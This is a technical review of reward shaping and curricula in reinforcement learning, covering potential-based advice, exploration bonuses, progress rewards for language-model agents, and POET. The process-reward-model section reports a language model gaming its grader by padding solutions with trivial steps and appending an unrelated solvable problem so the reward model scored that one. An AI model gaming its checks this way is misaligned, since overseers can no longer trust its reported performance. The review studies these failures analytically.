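People often have advice, such as "going right or down is usually good", but don't know how to express it as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method for converting any such advice into a potential automatically. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the method can change the best policy.

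The expert assigns a reward, advice(s, a), to each action, for example 1 if it is recommended and 0 if not. Besides its usual Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ(s, a), which estimates the return it would get if its reward were −advice(s, a). The shaping reward for taking a in s and then a' in s' is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

with the newer version of the table on arrival and the older one on departure. Once the table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

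Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

which rearranges to F = advice(s, a). The agent ends up receiving the advice as a plain bonus, which is what the potential was supposed to prevent.

The guarantee fails because this potential depends on the action. From any point on, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions available in a state and so can change which one looks best. An agent can correct for this by adding Φ(s, a) back to the shaped Q-value whenever it compares actions. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent must add the current potential each time. Harutyunyan and colleagues had thought the initial potential was enough, which is true only for the first move. Because they had set the initial potential to zero, they added nothing.

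The original experiments did not reveal the mistake because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues reran them on a 20-by-20 grid, with a bonus for going right or down towards the goal, and on a version of Cart Pole. In both, the agent learned faster with the advice. They then built a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gave a bonus of 1 for every move away from it. With their discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal earns 1 by entering it. If it keeps stepping away and coming back, the expert's discounted bonuses add up to 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. Over 50 runs the shaped agent failed to converge on the best policy, and more random exploration did not help.

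Adding the current potential back fixed this, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with none. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. The correction then subtracts more for a recommended action than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which discourages that action.

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the final reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

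Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 over C episodes. The advice affects which actions the agent tries but never enters the Q-values, so the agent has no false values to unlearn once the advice ends. PIES found the best policy on the small grid despite the bad expert. With good advice, it beat both the unadvised agent and the corrected method on the large grid and Cart Pole.

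These results make PIES look somewhat better than it is, because Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each experiment. On the small grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice. A long fade would also remove bad advice eventually, but the agent would follow it for longer.

### Bonuses for exploring

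An *exploration bonus* rewards the agent for reaching something new, so it needs no expert. The simplest kind counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives a larger reward for rarely visited ones. Another kind rewards surprising observations. In Random Network Distillation (RND), one neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large for observations unlike those the agent has seen before.

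Such a bonus can pull the agent away from its task. The best-known case is the "noisy TV". Researchers put a screen of flashing random images in a simulated maze and rewarded the agent for reaching places where it couldn't predict what would happen next. The agent became "addicted" to watching, in the words of Forbes and colleagues. Random images never become predictable, so the bonus never runs out. If watching gives a reward of 0.02 per step and γ = 0.99, watching forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as a goal that gives a reward of 1 immediately. RND is less vulnerable to noise, but it can still make agents seek out danger once they have used up the easy novelty.

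A novelty bonus depends on the agent's whole history, so the designer can't write it as a fixed potential of the state. Forbes and colleagues' method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), pays the bonuses as usual and claims them back on the last step, with interest to make up for discounting. With bonus Fₙ at step n and N steps in the episode, the last step pays

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ), where n = N

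instead of its own bonus. Take an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two. The bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 at the start. The final charge is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35, which discounting also reduces to 1.9.

At any step, each bonus the agent has yet to receive will be cancelled by a later deduction. Only the deductions for earlier bonuses remain, and they are the same whatever the agent does next, so the bonuses can't change which action is best. This argument requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. Count-based and RND bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the agent for keeping its options open, generally do not.

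A perfect learner would foresee the deduction at the end of the episode and ignore the bonuses. PBIM is useful because real learners are slow to connect that deduction with what they did near the beginning. But they may also come to see late states as bad simply because the deduction happens there. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus.

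*Generalized reward matching* (GRM) extends PBIM by letting the designer choose when to reclaim each bonus. The schedule must reclaim every bonus exactly once and never before the agent receives it. Reclaiming each bonus immediately leaves no bonus, and waiting until the end gives PBIM. With a delay of one step, the agent receives its current bonus minus a slightly enlarged copy of the previous one, so it gains only when novelty rises. In two small environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, PBIM and GRM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

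### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the same group (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on a much harder problem, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents without an exploration bonus seldom score. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the bonuses had a discount factor of 0.99, so PBIM multiplies the earliest bonuses by about 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹, when it reclaims them. As a result, the agent stood still and never scored a point. PBIM had previously worked in episodes of up to 640 steps, for which the factor is only about 620.

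The ADOPS method changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse the ranking given by the final reward. One network estimates the final reward that the current policy will collect from the current state onward (V), and another estimates the bonuses it will collect (W). For a particular action, let Q be the expected final return, F the immediate bonus and W' the estimate of later bonuses from the next state. With bonuses included, the policy's value is V + W and the action's value is Q + F + γW'.

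- If Q < V, the action is worse than the policy's average on the final reward. If its overall value is nevertheless at least V + W, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the overall value falls just below V + W.
- If Q ≥ V but the overall value is below V + W, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are equal.

Suppose V = 1, W = 0.5, Q = 0.8, F = 0.5 and γW' = 0.4. The action is 0.2 worse than the policy on the final reward, but its overall value is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7, compared with 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the policy. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus to just under 0.3. If the bonus were 0.1, the action's overall value would be 1.3, and ADOPS would not change the bonus. ADOPS thus lets actions differ in their long-run bonus, which PBIM and GRM do not allow.

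The proof assumes accurate estimates and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action would be clearly better. Early estimates are poor in a game where the agent has hardly scored, so Forbes and colleagues (2025) also tested a variant, ADOPES, that phases the correction in gradually. All agents used RND as the underlying bonus and were compared by average game score. The researchers divided the game's points by 1,000 instead of using the common method of clipping them to the range from −1 to 1, because clipping would make 1,000 points worth the same as 2,000 and might itself change the best policy.

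| Method | Runs | Score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | never scored |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES, fading the bonus | 20 | lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher (p = 0.038) |

The evidence against the older methods is fairly strong here, at least for long episodes, and all three ADOPS variants clearly beat PIES. There is weaker evidence that ADOPS improves on plain RND. The paper reports a significant advantage over RND only for the ADOPES variant, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, so the claim that ADOPS leaves it unchanged rests on the proof and its assumptions, not on the higher scores.

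### What fading ensures

In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues tested a modified version of PIES. They multiplied the RND bonus by a weight that fell to zero halfway through training, whereas the original PIES, by Behboudian and colleagues, faded an influence on the choice of actions. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The early success may have had little to do with the fading itself, since a weaker bonus seems to suit this game. ADOPES also learned faster there when Forbes and colleagues halved its bonus.

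Fading a bonus to zero ensures that the agent eventually trains on the final reward alone, so the best policy is again the right one, but the agent may not reach that policy or even keep what it has learned. In deep sea with twenty rows, the bonus for moving right means that raising p, the probability of moving right, increases the expected return from any starting point. Without the bonus, raising p increases the return only when p is above about 0.67. An agent that has passed 0.67 by the time the bonus disappears therefore goes on to the treasure, while one still at 0.6 goes back to always moving left, as if it had never had the bonus.

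So the schedule has to match the agent's progress, which the designer can't know in advance. A safer rule is to reduce the bonus only once the agent regularly earns the final reward. But if the bonus keeps the agent from learning the task, as with the noisy TV, the agent may never reach that point, and the bonus would stay at full strength.

### Changing the best policy on purpose

A designer who has to deliver a good policy within a fixed budget may reasonably give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, plain RND outscored PBIM and GRM, even though they have the guarantee and it does not. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that exploration bonuses may change the best policy but in practice help agents learn better ones. An agent that would otherwise never see a reward gains little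 from a guarantee about a policy it has no chance of finding. Giving partial credit to programs that pass only some of their tests sacrifices the guarantee for the same reason.

Another good reason to change the best policy is that the final reward leaves out something the designer wants. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching the door, and the designer adds a penalty for hitting furniture, the best policy should change. Turning that penalty into a potential or fading it out would be a mistake, because it belongs in the final reward.

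When the bonus is only meant to help the agent earn the final reward, designers usually multiply it by a small factor and keep reducing that factor until the unwanted behaviour stops. Forbes and colleagues (2024) object that this may also weaken exploration and gives no general guarantee. Reducing the bonus is still worthwhile if the designer measures progress on the final reward alone and saves copies of the agent during training. In a run like the one in *Montezuma's Revenge* where the bonus faded, the best policy on the final reward may be one that the agent had before the bonus ran out.

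## Progress rewards for language-model agents

A language-model agent that repairs software may read files, edit them and run commands for fifty steps before it receives any reward. If the repair fails while other attempts succeed, GRPO makes all fifty steps less probable, including the ones that found the bug. A *progress reward* credits intermediate steps, such as opening the faulty file. Designers now often base such rewards on a pretrained model's estimate of the agent's progress. Deriving the rewards from a potential can keep them from changing which policies are optimal, but with some training methods it also removes nearly all of their learning signal.

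### The history as the state

In a grid world, the state is the agent's cell. A software agent's state has to include more than the contents of the disk, because reading a file may be the most useful step of an episode even though it leaves the disk unchanged. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent's decisions depend on its whole context: the task, its earlier actions and reasoning, and everything its tools have returned.

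Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a potential may depend on such a history. If h is the list of states visited so far and h' the same list with one more state, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(h') − Φ(h)

The terms still cancel along a path because each step starts with the history that the previous step ended with, so the best policy stays the same. Okudo and Yamada use a potential equal to a constant times the number of subgoals reached so far. A potential that depended only on the agent's position could not reflect this count, because an agent that has fetched a document and returned may be exactly where it started.

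Their proof sums rewards over a task that never ends. When episodes do end, the final potential must be zero, which matters more for histories than for cells because a history never repeats, so its potential can rise without limit. If Φ is the number of words written so far and γ = 1, an agent that writes 500 words gains 500 points, and only a 500-point penalty on the last step cancels them.

### What GRPO's group average removes

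The effect of a potential on GRPO follows from the definitions in a few lines. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let γ = 1 and let the final potential be zero. A rollout with final reward Rᵢ then has a shaped total of Rᵢ − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All rollouts in a group share the prompt, so their mean also falls by Φ(s₀), and their standard deviation does not change:

Aᵢ = [(Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))] / standard deviation = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

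The potential cancels out of the advantages. If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the prompt has a potential of 0.2, their shaped totals are 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, which give the same advantages as the original rewards. If all four rollouts fail, every total is −0.2 and every advantage is zero, so even a perfect potential does not remove the zero-reward barrier.

*Length Value Model* (2026) gives the central step, which is that all rollouts from one starting state get the same offset when the final potential is zero. *PhysEDA* (2026), on chip design, includes the related point that a policy-gradient baseline absorbs Φ(s₀). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can remove other bonuses too. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an equal bonus for every correct rollout cancels, because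 rewards of 1.5 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

The result requires the shaping reward and the total reward to use the same discount factor. If the shaping uses γ = 0.99 but the trainer adds up the rewards without discounting, every intermediate state lowers the total by 0.01 times its potential. A hundred intermediate states with a potential of 0.5 each then lower it by 0.5, which gives the agent an incentive to take fewer steps.

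The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy also requires the final potential to be zero. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a learned shaping term to a language model's reward, written as a sum of potential differences between tokens. In a proof sketch, Chu argues that this sum doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished response, which the policy chooses. The shaping network gives different scores to different responses to the same prompt, so the term acts as a second reward. Chu's model scored 53.4% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 44.5% for plain GRPO, but this gain can't be attributed to shaping that preserves the optimal policy.

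### Rewards counted from each step onward

Other policy-gradient methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. With shaping, the return from step t onward is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), where Gₜ is the return without it. The method multiplies this number by ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes the chosen action a more probable in state s. On average, the extra term contributes nothing:

E[Φ(s)∇log π(a|s)] = Φ(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = Φ(s)∇1 = 0

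The sum runs over all actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this proof for any *baseline*, a number that depends on the state but not the action and that the method subtracts from the return. A potential is such a baseline, so it changes how much the gradient varies between samples but not its expected value.

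Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between a right action, which earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one, which earns 0. Suppose also that the network's only parameter is the log-odds of the right action. The direction is then +½ after the right action and −½ after the wrong one.

| Potential of the state | Update after the right action | Update after the wrong action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
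| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −2.00 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

A potential of 0.5, the state's true value under this policy, removes all the noise. With a potential of 5, each time the agent takes the right action it becomes less likely to repeat that action, and only averaging over many samples corrects this. A good potential therefore helps an agent learn more from the successes it already has. If the policy never succeeds, the expected gradient is zero with or without the potential, and any change a single batch makes to the network is noise.

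### Methods that learn values step by step

Q-learning can gain more from shaping because it updates its Q-table after every move, using a reward that includes the shaping term. An agent that takes the highest-valued action may then choose differently the next time it visits that state, reach new states and find the goal before it has earned any final reward. This is the head start in Wiewiora's equivalence, and it fades as the Q-values converge.

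Actor-critic methods lie in between. They adjust the policy by gradients, but a second network, the critic, estimates the value V(s) of each state. Many of them compute advantages with the formula from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Adding a shaping reward to rₜ is equivalent to replacing V by V + Φ. With λ = 1, the terms in V + Φ cancel along the path, so the potential is again only a baseline. With λ below 1, they cancel only partly, so an untrained critic plus a good potential can favour a promising step in an episode that fails, until the critic learns to subtract the potential.

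### A potential learned from pictures

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, derive a potential for simulated robot arms from a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. The robot first explores without guidance. The program then draws random pairs of camera images from this experience and asks the model which image is closer to a goal described in words. A small network learns a score r for each image from these answers. It treats the chance that image 1 wins as

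e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A sigmoid function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The potential is 0.9 times that value, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1. In terminal states, the potential is zero. Whenever new answers change the network, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The robot learned with soft actor-critic, which a potential can help because it estimates Q-values step by step. It practised four tasks from the Meta-World collection and three in a cluttered simulated kitchen. The final reward was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position. Müller and Kudenko compared their method with the final reward alone, with a hand-made reward that used exact distances, and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. They added the final reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair, and ran each combination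 five times.

| Task | Correct answers | Score as potential, against final reward alone | Score as plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | faster, and ahead of the hand-made reward | interfered with learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | faster | similar gain |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | slightly better | fell below final reward alone |
| Open door | 48.5% | slightly better | fell below final reward alone |
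| Open microwave | 75.3% | faster | similar gain |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Switch on light | 60.4% | faster | interfered with learning |

The last two columns agree well with theory, because the same imperfect scores that misled the agent as a plain reward did no lasting harm as a potential. It is less clear why the potential helped so much. The answers about the window were barely more accurate than always choosing the first image, which would be right 49.5% of the time. In the Meta-World tasks, the model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of what the images showed.

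Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with artificial answers of known accuracy and trained 20 agents on the door task at each level. Learning became faster at accuracies of 60% and above. But even when every answer was wrong, the agents recovered from a slow start and overtook those trained with the final reward alone. The theorem doesn't predict this, since it guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the shaping made the robot explore more efficiently. If so, part of the gain in the other tasks may have come from extra movement rather than the model's knowledge.

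### A potential from a language model's score

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, ask a language model for a number directly. The model first splits the task into subgoals. A captioning program describes the current state s in words, and the model scores from 0 to 1 how far the active subgoal g has advanced. The potential is

Φ(s, g) = c × score

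for a positive constant c. A separate network chooses the actions. An actor-critic method trains it, and it receives the state and an encoding of the active subgoal. When a checking program decides that the subgoal is complete, the next one becomes active. The model also revises the plan at regular intervals and when the agent is stuck.

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal. They tested this on a three-state task in which two forward moves earn a reward of 1, and any other move gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the start. Going forward remained optimal under all four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

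The test is weaker than it looks because it doesn't set the final potential to zero. With a potential of 1 in every state, the reported best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71. A final potential of zero would have lowered it to −0.1. In the same task, a potential of −2 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would make going forward worth −0.72, less than the −0.47 from moving between the first two states forever. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 rules out this case, but not a failed ending that the model scores as close to success.

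Their algorithm has another gap. It scores the states before and after a move against the same subgoal, even if the subgoal changes when the agent reaches the new state. Suppose γ and c are both 1 and the agent picks up a key. The new state scores 1 for "get the key" at the end of that move but 0 for "open the door" at the start of the next, so the next move doesn't subtract the point. If a revised plan later includes getting the key again, an agent that has dropped it could earn the point twice. Both gaps are easy to close by setting the final potential to zero and scoring each new state against the subgoal that will be active on the next move.

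There is little evidence yet about learning speed. Hounwanou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals and contained an average of 5.3 superfluous ones. A small training run on a key-and-door task showed that the system works from end to end, but also exposed a failure in which the checking program did not recognise the wording of the model's subgoals. The researchers don't claim that the system beats any baseline, and they still plan to compare it with eight.

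### Keeping part of the potential on purpose

Zhao and colleagues deliberately give up the guarantee. Their system uses the task description and one successful expert run to write an ordered list of milestones for each task, and gives each milestone a value from 0 to 1. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential. In tests on household and science tasks, pretrained models correctly identified the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, and picked the right milestone 74.7% of the time.

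Each step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step on, including shaping rewards, discounted by γρ per step. This is the actor-critic formula above with the progress score in place of the critic and ρ in place of λ. In a failed rollout with γ = 1, for example, the potential might rise from 0 to 0.4, stay there for a step and drop to 0 at the end, which gives shaping rewards of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The first step's credit is 0 with ρ = 1, but 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3 with ρ = 0.5, so the agent learns from the failed attempt. Zhao and colleagues state that shaping with ρ below 1 no longer preserves the best policy.

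The method outperformed GRPO on all three small models in both test environments, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, with three runs per comparison. But GRPO had neither the expert's milestones nor the larger model's judgement, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this extra information.

Several methods for tool-using agents also credit a step with the rise in potential it causes. *PGPO* (2026) estimates its potentials from statistics of the rollout group. *TACO* (2026) tests whether the agent would answer correctly before and after it uses a tool. It presents the invariance theorem as an argument for this form of reward, not as a guarantee for the whole training method.

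The ideal potential for such step credit is the current policy's chance of success, because the average increase in potential after an action then equals the action's advantage. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated this chance by cutting each mathematics solution at five points and sampling four continuations from each. The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. With equal tokens, however, it completed only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and scored 14.3 points lower. With equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. The experiments used short problems and small models. Long agent tasks might benefit more from step credit, but their continuations would also require more compute.

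### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is trained to judge each step of a solution. Its judgments are usually used directly as rewards in training, so they are not subtracted at the end of the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can make an agent prefer longer episodes or put off finishing.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, measured what can go wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and a process reward model that judged every step and then the whole solution. One version of the reward was

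0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the solution is judged correct, otherwise 0)

The trained model began to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. If two steps are wrong each time, this padding raises the share of correct steps from 17/19 (89%) to 37/39 (95%) without correcting either error. Average step counts and training rewards rose together. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

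Rewarding only the overall verdict did not prevent exploitation either. When Rahman and colleagues left out their rules for formatting answers, the trained model learned to append an unrelated problem it could solve, and the reward model graded that one instead. With two of their reward models, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

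Using the share of correct steps as a potential would remove the incentive for padding, because the last step would cancel the bonus. Under GRPO, however, it would also cancel everything the step judgements add. Rahman and colleagues instead kept the verdict as the reward and enforced the format rules. With a reward model that explains each judgement before giving it, they reached an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the known correct answers. On three of those benchmarks, using step judgements only to decide which steps received the rollout's advantage raised the score further, from 41.1% to 44.0%. Even then, the number of steps kept growing unless the reward included a penalty for it.

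## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

A curriculum changes the tasks instead of the reward. Choosing the intermediate tasks is hard because a useful one may look nothing like the goal. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) leaves the choice to an algorithm. POET starts with one simulated walker on flat ground, generates harder obstacle courses, trains a walker for each, and tries the walkers on one another's courses. It has no target course. Wang and colleagues call the process *open-ended* because it is meant to keep producing new tasks for as long as computing power and the range of possible courses allow.

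### The loop

The walker is a two-dimensional body on two legs. A small neural network reads 24 measurements, ten of them distances to the terrain, and drives the motors in the hips and knees. At each step the reward is

130 × forward movement − 5 × change in hull angle − 0.00035 × torque

unless the walker falls, which gives −100 and ends the episode. An episode also ends at the finish line or after 2,000 steps. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

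A short list of numbers describes each course: ranges for stump height, gap width and stair height, plus the number of stairs and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout. POET mutates a course by slightly changing some of these numbers, for example by moving one end of the gap range by 0.4.

A course may reproduce once its walker scores at least 200 on it. POET generates 512 mutated children and gives each one a copy of its parent's walker. If the copy scores below 50 or above 300, POET discards the child as too hard or too easy. A walker that scores 310 on flat ground might score 180 on a child with low stumps, which POET keeps, and 10 on a child with high stumps, which it discards. POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty, the average distance between the numbers that define a child and those of its five nearest neighbours among all present and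 past courses. (According to the paper's main text, the children with the lowest scores get in first, but its pseudocode ranks them by novelty.) Before admitting a child, POET also tries the other walkers on it and checks the 50 to 300 range again. When there are more than 20 courses, POET removes the oldest along with their walkers.

Each walker trains on its own course by *evolution strategies* (ES). The program makes 512 copies of the network, adds random noise εᵢ to the weights of each copy, runs each copy for one episode, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that did well:

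change in weights = α/(nσ) × Σ Eᵢεᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and α the learning rate. Eᵢ is the score of copy i, which the program replaces with the copy's rank.

At regular intervals, POET tests every walker on every other course, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best candidate outscores the course's current walker, a copy of the candidate replaces it. Wang and colleagues call this *transfer*.

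### Walkers that stop at the first gap

Wang and colleagues tested whether ES alone could solve courses that POET had invented and solved. They trained new walkers from scratch on five of these courses, with five runs of up to 16,000 training steps on each.

| Main obstacle | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very high stairs | 24.0 |
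| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

POET's walkers scored at least 230 on all five. The directly trained walkers moved forward and then froze. At the first wide gap, one slowly lowered a foot to the bottom and balanced there until time ran out.

Standing still at a gap can score better on average than trying to cross it. Let q be the chance that a copy of the walker gets across when it tries. If crossing adds 20 points and falling subtracts 100, trying raises the average score only if 20q is greater than 100(1 − q), which requires q to be above 83%. ES uses ranks instead of raw scores, which lowers the threshold to 50%. A copy that falls ranks below the copies that stand still, whether it loses 1 point or 100, and a copy that crosses ranks above them. But a beginner's copies cross much less than half the time, so each update makes the walker more cautious. Standing still is a local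 optimum, like always moving left in deep sea.

### A single path of harder courses

Wang and colleagues also tested the approach a designer would naturally try, which is to start with flat ground and make it gradually harder. For each target course, they trained a walker on a sequence of courses in which each obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one mutation step towards the target. The walker moved to the next course when it scored 200, the same score that allows a course to reproduce in POET. This control received as many ES steps as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors, including ancestors reached through transfers.

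The POET researchers sorted the target courses by three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard "Hardcore" version of this walking task are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Courses that meet one, two or all three conditions are labeled "challenging", "very challenging" and "extremely challenging", respectively. Reaching a maximum gap width of 6.0 from flat ground takes at least 14 mutations, because the first gap mutation sets the maximum to 0.8 and each later one changes it by 0.4.

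Training along a single path often solved challenging courses but failed on the two harder classes. POET solved courses in all three classes in each of its three runs, and took an average of 2,178 iterations to solve an extremely challenging course after creating it.

### The kneeling walker

One walker's history suggests that training on a single course can leave a walker stuck with a poor gait. On flat ground, it learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET generated a child of the flat course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker there. The copy kept stumbling over the stumps in its crouch, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tried it on the original flat course, where it beat the kneeling walker and replaced it. After further training on flat ground, it scored 349. Wang and colleagues also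 trained the kneeling walker separately for 3,000 iterations without transfer. It never stood up and scored 309.

Both scores are well above 230, so the gain was a better gait on a course that the walker could already finish. Small changes to the crouch didn't help on flat ground, but the crouch failed often enough on the stumps that standing scored higher. Once the walker could stand, ordinary training on flat ground improved its stride. This is only one walker, though, and one with different starting weights might have learned to stand on flat ground straight away.

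For a broader test, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off. These runs covered much less of the space of possible courses and solved no extremely challenging ones. However, the comparison seems to have favoured the full version. In a full run, walkers from other courses were tried on a course about 18,900 times, and each time up to 19 of them took one training step. That adds up to about 360,000 steps, on top of about 500,000 steps of ordinary training. If the runs without transfer were otherwise the same, as the description suggests, they had about 40% less training. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra training rather than from stepping stones.

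### How far the claim of unreachability goes

Wang and colleagues conclude that POET can discover abilities "that could not be learned in any other way". There is strong evidence that direct training with ES fails on the courses they tested. Five runs all scored below 40 against a mark of 230, which is unlikely to be bad luck, and the freezing explains the low scores.

The choice of courses is a bigger problem. Every course entered the comparison because POET had solved it, so POET could not lose. If two methods each solve a random 10% of a large set of hard courses, and we test both on the courses the first one solved, the first scores 100% and the second about 10%, although they are equally good. Nobody tested POET on a list of hard courses chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. For a designer with one course in mind, the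 comparison shows that direct training may well get stuck, but not how likely POET is to do better.

The equal budgets count only the computation used for the target's line of ancestors, whereas POET needed a whole run, about ten days on 256 processor cores, to find out which lines would succeed. This accounting is reasonable for someone who wants the whole collection of courses and walkers, but solving a single course this way still requires the entire search.

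None of the control experiments changed the reward. Without the penalty for falling, a walker that tried to cross a gap and fell would score about as well as one that stood still, so standing still might no longer be a local optimum. A designer could train without the penalty, or add it late in training, and still evaluate the finished walker on the original reward. The experiments therefore show that a curriculum got past this local optimum, but not that reward shaping would have failed.

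POET's experiments also provide little evidence about sparse rewards. The walker earns points for every bit of forward movement, so even a beginner gets a useful signal. POET's admission rule relies on these partial rewards. If the reward were 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, a single failed attempt would score 0 whether the walker had almost finished the course or had no hope of finishing it.

### Enhanced POET

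The original POET can also run out of new kinds of course to generate, because its courses consist of a few kinds of obstacle with fixed maximum sizes. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to this network, so early courses are flat or gently sloping and later ones can take almost any shape.

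With such courses, POET can no longer measure novelty by comparing lists of obstacle sizes. The new measure compares how the walkers rank on each course. POET runs all present and past walkers on a course, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. If three walkers score 300, 250 and 150 on flat ground, their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a gentle slope they might score 280, 230 and 140, which gives the same ranks and so a distance of zero from flat ground. If they score 60, 120 and 240 among stumps, the order reverses and the distance is √2, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge, unlike the slope. The measure works for any type of task, but on the original courses POET needed 82% more training steps with it than with the hand-made measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

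Enhanced POET also has a stricter test for transfer. To replace a course's current walker, a walker from another course must now beat the best of the current one's last five scores, both on arrival and after one training step. The share of tests that ended in a replacement fell from 50% to 22%, while POET produced courses of the same difficulty and variety with 80% of the computation. These figures suggest that many of the earlier replacements were due to lucky scores, although Wang and colleagues (2019) had presented the high replacement rate as a sign of how often transfer helps.

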